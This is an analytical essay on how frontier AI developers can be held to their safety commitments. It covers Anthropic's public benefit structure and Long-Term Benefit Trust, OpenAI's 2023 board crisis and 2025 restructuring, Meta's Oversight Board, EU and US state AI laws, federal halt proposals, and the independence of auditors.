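A company that distrusts government officials can instead limit its leaders through its own legal structure. Its charter, the founding document it files with a state, can let people outside management choose directors or sue over a broken commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such structures, but OpenAI's failed its most serious test in 2023.

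### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, run it for the benefit of its shareholders. A public benefit corporation also has a public purpose in its charter, which its directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

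This duty leaves directors a lot of freedom. They can justify holding back a dangerous model by citing humanity's interests, or releasing it by citing the shareholders'. Delaware courts will normally accept either choice if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't oblige it to give up any particular opportunity.

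Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Before Anthropic listed, 2% of its shares would have been worth $30 billion, based on the $1.5 trillion valuation in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, which made it far easier for a shareholder who cares about safety to bring a case, though not to win one. People harmed by Anthropic's models can't use this rule unless they own shares.

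Outsiders may also struggle to detect a breach. The law requires the company to report to shareholders on its public purpose only every two years, and the company doesn't have to publish the report.

A company can give up its status as a public benefit corporation if its board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves, unless its charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, which held the status under Nevada law, had dropped it by May 2024. CNBC reported this more than a year later.

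### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public choose them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trust agreement may contain further rules about who can serve.

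Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a purpose instead (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Members of the public can't enforce the trust agreement, but Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the company itself could, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough.

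The trust at first chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and gained more seats as time passed and the company raised money. By early October 2026 it was entitled to four of seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he would normally have won if the two groups had voted against each other. The trustees could have regained their majority by filling the empty seat.

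They have no authority over daily management or strategy, and can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to block it, or replace them with people who would. They receive advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it isn't clear that this includes ordinary product launches.

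Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new structure has five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of other directors |
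| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the 50.1%. If there is no majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' control. Once most founders have left, their special share disappears and directors start serving overlapping three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly.

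The founders and the trust can therefore elect the whole board between them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic knew of no direct precedent for this structure among public companies. The structure also exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's usual independence rules, and the company has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations.

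### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it gave no percentages. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

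Anthropic published its stock market filing four days later. Mowshowitz read it as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust has more power when the two groups are divided, because the founders can't overrule it without the employees' help.

Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen are mostly known for running large organisations. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, a kind of committee the White House Accord calls for. A drug company's chief executive knows something about testing dangerous products, but the committee will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to explain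 what a model can do.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. The trust did not prevent this, although the trustees may have agreed with the decision.

### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

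On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita attributed the dismissal to safety concerns, but a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the reason. The board had clear authority to dismiss him whatever the reason.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

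The directors still had their formal power, and nobody had changed the rules or gone to court. But using that power could have left them in charge of a nearly empty company. Its employees might then have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit to supervise them. Even a director who cared only about OpenAI's mission could reasonably have concluded that giving in was better.

### The 2025 restructuring

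In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. American charities can't freely give away their assets, and state attorneys general are responsible for protecting them for the public. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

It completed a revised restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation and the old cap on investors' returns disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions, including these:

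- The Foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the business's board, whose meetings the chair may observe.
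- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The second condition is much stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. A director of OpenAI can't defend an unsafe release by pointing to the money it would make. But the directors decide what is safe, and they could sincerely believe that releasing a risky model serves the mission better than leaving the market to a rival.

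The attorneys general are the main outsiders who can enforce these conditions. Shareholders might be able to sue over a condition that is also in the business's charter, but most would gain little by delaying a product. Employees, customers and the public can only complain to the two states. Tallarita warned that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. They would also have trouble noticing a breach, because the committee does not meet in public. It is unclear, for instance, whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

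Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's mission, relying partly on a "founding agreement" that OpenAI would work for the public benefit. Tallarita doubted that the agreement was a real contract, and noted that it applied only "when applicable", which left the board to decide when that was. A more detailed contract could forbid particular transactions, but it could not specify in advance whom to hire as chief executive or when to dismiss them.

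The attorneys general had the most influence before they agreed to the restructuring, because OpenAI wanted to avoid a legal fight over it. To enforce its terms now, they would have to go to court and prove a breach. The Foundation and the business also had almost the same directors at first, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. After one year, the agreement required at least two Foundation directors to stay off the business's board.

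### Founder and parent control

Meta has no comparable structure. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. When he delayed a model over safety concerns in 2026, he didn't need to persuade impatient shareholders, but nobody could have forced him to delay it if he had wanted to go ahead. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

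*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares founder control at Anthropic to Zuckerberg's and Musk's control of their companies. The trust is the main difference, because neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has to work with a board someone else chose.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind agreed to its sale in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its work on artificial general intelligence. After the sale, DeepMind had little leverage to enforce that condition. Google never named the board's members, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had also ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence.

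### Hall's proposal for an outside board

The political economist Andy Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, criticises the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and opposed torture but left no institution to hold his successors to his values.

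Hall takes three principles from the history of constitutions. Power must be divided, so that those who want to keep their share resist anyone who tries to seize all of it. Limits must be self-enforcing, as in the English settlement after 1688. And institutions must outlast the people who create them, because a company's next leaders may not share its founders' values.

As a first step, he proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members. Its only job would be to prevent a dictatorship, whether by the company, by a government using its models or by an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or in response to a petition from employees. A weaker version of the board could only warn the public.

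The petition is useful because engineers may notice a danger before the board does. It would also let employees act together without threatening to resign. But employees may side with their managers, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

Hall expects companies to object that rivals won't accept the same limits. He suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do too, or it could accept review first and make it embarrassing for them to refuse. He also argues that a company with credible limits may attract better researchers and more trust.

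That last argument matters because the English Crown kept needing Parliament's money, while a company would need nothing from Hall's board except permission. The company would have little reason to renew the contract unless customers, recruits or insurers valued the board's approval.

Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, agrees that Anthropic's document doesn't bind the company, and points out that the document doesn't cover some specialised models, including those for military use. Hall would accept a private enforcer, such as a trust or an insurer, if the company couldn't dismiss it, but Abiri thinks only public institutions have the authority to decide what values such models should have.

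In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI model. The resulting principles overlapped only about 50% with Anthropic's own. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine measures than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and performed about as well on language and reasoning tests. The experiment suggests that public participation is practical, but Anthropic still decided what to do with the answers.

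### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Hall, who has worked on oversight at Meta, cites the company's Oversight Board as an example of a private enforcer. Its members are outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it initially committed $130 million, and can't dismiss members for ruling against the company.

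| Question | Meta's Oversight Board | Hall's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule? | Meta writes its own content policies. Changing the board's charter also requires the agreement of the board and its trustees. | The company could not rewrite the contract alone |
| Who can see a breach? | The board relies heavily on what Meta tells it | The board would have a contractual right to internal information |
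| Who can punish it? | The board can overturn decisions on posts and publish criticism, but can't fine Meta | The board could delay a release or warn the public |
| What does it cost to leave? | Embarrassment. Meta can also decline to provide more money once its existing commitments run out. | Whatever the contract and the courts impose |

Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of the 20 cases it decided by the end of 2021. Users had submitted more than a million appeals, so these rulings covered a tiny share of the disputes.

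The board's wider recommendations are only advisory. In 2023 it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta was required to remove the video and did so. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta refused.

Meta's Oversight Board counts most of its recommendations as carried out or in progress, so its advice has an effect. But Meta can ignore the board when it wants to make a large change quickly. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

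The board also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. An AI company could leave out the one test result that would have justified a delay, so Hall's right of access to internal deliberations matters as much as the 90 days.

Restoring or removing one post costs Meta almost nothing. Delaying a major release by 90 days would cost an AI developer much more, especially with open-weight rivals close behind. The Oversight Board's record shows that a company will obey an outside body on small matters for years, but it is little evidence that one would obey when the stakes are that large.

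### Do investors and suppliers make these structures hollow?

Some critics think a charter, trust or board binds a company only until it interferes with profit. If a board holds back a model, investors can refuse to put in more money and suppliers can offer chips and jobs to someone else. Tallarita adds that investors rarely invest large sums without asking for some control.

Anthropic has given its investors little formal control, but it has made large commitments to its suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly, the commitments due in the year to September 2027 come to about $17 billion every 90 days. If Anthropic delayed a new model, it could still sell its older ones, but its directors, whoever had appointed them,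 would have to consider those bills.

Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose. The share sale still set a record, so buyers apparently either did not expect that purpose to cost them much or thought the company's growth would make up for it.

Critics also worry that an elaborate structure will make lawmakers feel less need to regulate. This risk is real because a trust or safety committee that insiders can overrule sounds much stronger than it is.

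Defenders can reply that these structures affect who leads a company and what it has to disclose. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the board, which could replace the chief executive. Being a public benefit corporation also gives directors a legal defence when they turn down money, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's demands.

The best evidence for this reply comes from OpenAI. Because it had started as a nonprofit, its restructuring raised charity-law questions that an ordinary company could have avoided. Two state officials could therefore demand conditions, and the Foundation kept its right to choose the directors. Investors and suppliers did not prevent this, probably because it harmed them much less than losing Altman and most of the staff would have.

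## Can laws and outside auditors bind the firms?

OpenAI accepted conditions on its restructuring partly because two state attorneys general could have challenged it under charity law. Most AI companies have never been charities, so officials can't use that law against them. A law written for AI developers can cover all of them, whatever their charters say.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety promises legal force. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and to follow it.

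Only the legislature can change that duty. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and it would have allowed the change even if the pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework.

Breaches are now somewhat easier to detect, because companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. The law doesn't require an outside audit, though. The state attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation. To escape the law entirely, a company would have to leave one of its largest markets, where most of the leading developers are based.

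SB 53 therefore makes it unlawful for a company to break its safety promises, while leaving it free to weaken them.

### The rules already passed

| Law | Who has to comply | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
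| California's SB 53 (main duties) | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the number of operations (individual calculations) used to train it exceeds a threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

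The European Commission can demand documents and have independent experts test a model. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so a dangerous one could be in use for months before officials act.

Illinois has gone further than the other states on audits. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These compliance audits check whether a company follows the rules and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

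California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have set up a system of private certifiers much like the one Dean Ball proposed. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to trace, but companies could still choose which registered auditor to hire.

### What the largest EU fine would cost Anthropic

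The EU's maximum fine depends on a company's revenue in the preceding financial year. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. The company took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion.

If obeying the rules delayed a new Anthropic model by three months, the company could keep selling its older models, but some customers would leave for a rival. As a rough guess, the delay would cost it a tenth of one quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion.

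On that guess, the delay costs slightly more than the largest possible fine. The company might also escape the fine. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of paying the full $1.5 billion, the expected cost of a breach is $750 million, so breaking the rule would be cheaper whenever a delay costs more than about 4.4% of a quarter's revenue.

The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (an invented share), losing that market would cost it about $3.4 billion a quarter. But the Commission might hesitate to cut off European businesses that rely on the model, and companies sometimes choose to withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images as well as text.

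State fines are tiny compared with the firms' revenue. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it would take in that much in about eight minutes. The fine alone would not make a company delay an important model, though a company can commit many violations at once, and a lawsuit could also damage its reputation or reveal embarrassing documents.

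### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

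The Act binds all the companies whether or not they sign the code, so their answers are an imperfect guide to how willing they are to accept oversight. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, and the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. A company that expected to comply anyway therefore had good reason to sign. xAI's choice suggests that it objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to those on safety. Meta's refusal is the clearest sign of resistance, although a company could refuse the code and still run careful safety tests.

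The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have fined any by early December. It is too early to call enforcement weak. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million two years after opening a case against it.

### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. The proposals differ most in who could halt a model and in what would happen to state laws.

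| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Blocks new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| Representative Lori Trahan's November redraft | Unclear until the full text appears | Adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors | Overrides only weaker laws |
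| Senate draft, as reported in September | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests | Overrides state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed halt procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model, including its use inside the company, if it presented an imminent risk of a single incident that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The procedure has several steps:

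1. The secretary normally gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask the department for a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
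5. A federal court in Washington can review the final order.

A court could block the provisional order only in a case claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a similar order under this bill could begin and end before a judge had the power to review it. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by requiring the government to go to court first.

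However, the bill would stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have been useful in June, when the Commerce Department relied on export controls. But an official could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the risk of smaller cyberattacks.

A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. The maximum fine is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, so it might not be enough on its own to make a company comply. Anyone who deliberately broke the order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. Prison is probably the strongest deterrent in the bill, because executives can't pass a sentence on to shareholders.

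Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

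The Senate proposal is harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the proposal would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Such a duty can cover dangers nobody listed in advance, but it leaves courts to decide how much care is enough. Negotiators had not published a text.

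Those talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that by November he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

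Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, could become chair in January. Her plan would require independent audits before a developer releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That would give an auditor influence before release, when it matters most, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model between assessments.

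The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass by early January, it will expire with the old Congress, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Should federal law replace state law?

Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may drive some services out of certain states. His argument is stronger against broad state AI laws than against those in the table, which put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

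CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few safety rules for the largest developers would cost.

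State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act that would have restricted state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

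The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such time limit. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state law it was aimed at. The federal duties would also start later than the ban on state ones. Suppose Congress had passed that text on 1 March 2027:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States lose the power to impose the duties that the bill covers |
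| Late August 2027 | Deadline for federal rules on frameworks and on licensing assessors |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and arrange their first compliance audit |
| Late August 2028 or after | The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor, if the first licence follows the rules immediately |

For the first year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules even though no federal framework would be due yet. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

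Trahan's redraft would make the federal law only a minimum, so courts or officials would have to decide which state laws are stricter. A state law and the federal law might each be stricter in one respect. For example, the state might require companies to report incidents within 24 hours, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers more kinds of incident.

I think a floor is still better for binding the firms. If federal law replaces state law entirely, a company that wants weaker rules only has to persuade Congress or an official in charge of enforcement. With a floor, it also has to persuade the states with stricter laws. The companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, but the largest developers can afford that.

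### What makes an auditor independent

The value of a law that requires audits depends on the quality of the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to carry them out or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business. But she is right that a firm should not judge safety controls it helped to design, and that a company can get a favourable report by keeping its worst risks outside the audit's scope.

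Payment can affect an auditor's judgment. In a hypothetical case, an auditor expects to earn another $20 million in profit from an AI developer, then finds a serious flaw. Reporting the flaw makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to replace the auditor, an expected cost of $10 million. Hiding it carries a 10% chance that the regulator finds out and revokes a licence worth $60 million, an expected cost of $6 million, so the auditor does better by staying silent.

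One remedy is for the regulator to appoint the auditor for a fixed term, so that the developer can't replace it and reporting a flaw costs the auditor much less. Another is for the regulator to repeat more of the auditor's work. If that raises the chance of discovery to 20%, hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $12 million, and the auditor does better by reporting it.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that assessments depend on who pays for them. Rating agencies used to charge investors, then switched to charging the companies whose bonds they rated, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged them too.

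In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The fees can't explain all of this, because the agencies' models also failed to predict a nationwide fall in house prices.

The best test of the remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely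 to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories cut their pollution. But measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI model, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would be slower and more open to dispute.

Public inspection of auditors helps, but it hasn't solved the problem in finance. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and made independent directors responsible for hiring those auditors. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. It chooses many of these because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

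The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check:

| | Compliance audit | Licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| **Main question** | Does the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
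| **Frequency** | Once a year | At least every six months |
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The developer | The developer, from those the government has licensed |
| **Who receives the report first** | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | The developer and the government at the same time |

Developers would pay for the compliance audits, but couldn't make the fee depend on the result. The bill doesn't specify who pays for the licensed assessments, though presumably the developer that hires the assessor would. It also doesn't limit a developer's freedom to replace its auditor or assessor. Probably only a handful of companies would need a licensed assessor, so losing one client could seriously hurt an assessor's business.

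The licensed assessors would have much better access than outsiders have now. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models the company uses only internally. If the company restricted their access, the assessors would have to say so in their report. They would also have to notify the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

Without such an emergency, the assessors would have less influence. The developer must explain within 14 days how it plans to respond to their recommendations. The assessor then gives the developer an opinion on whether the plan is adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion on to the government. The bill would fine a company for refusing access or failing to respond, but it has no specific penalty for carrying out an inadequate plan.

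The standard is also loose, because an assessor has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could justify a great deal of risk by claiming that its model will help cure diseases. A list of required safeguards would be easier to check, but it could soon be out of date.

The bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. But under the bill, assessors would have little to fear from a careless assessment except losing their licence.

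### How far the embedded-evaluator pledges have got

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by early December. It is less clear how far OpenAI has got with its own pledge.

Evaluators who stay inside a company can notice things an occasional audit might miss, such as staff switching off a safeguard to meet a deadline. But they may also grow close to the people they are supposed to watch. Partly for this reason, US law requires the lead partners on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years.

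Under a voluntary pledge, the company chooses the evaluators and negotiates their terms. The most important term is whether they can take a serious finding to the public or the government without the company's permission. If they can't, the company still controls who learns of a breach. The company can also let the contract lapse, though this would bring some bad publicity.

The FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest developers, including those that never made the pledge, to give similar access for licensed assessments. Refusing could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Before any such requirement takes effect, the pledges may still be useful because evaluators and companies can work out how to share sensitive information, and lawmakers can copy what works.

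### How laws come undone

A company that can't prevent a law may still be able to weaken it later, as the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model did after democracy arrived, and doing so doesn't always require repealing the law.

The EU postponed part of its AI Act days before it was due to apply. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models were separate.

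There was a reasonable case for delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but a postponement rewards the companies that didn't prepare. If companies expect another delay, they have less reason to prepare for the new date, and officials may again find that too few are ready. Kydland and Prescott describe the same problem on a flood plain, where people build houses because they expect the government to protect them from floods once the houses are there.

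New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban.

Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over it but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since the state had already postponed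 the law once amid complaints from businesses.

The Trump administration has put pressure on other states. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill on AI safety plans was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

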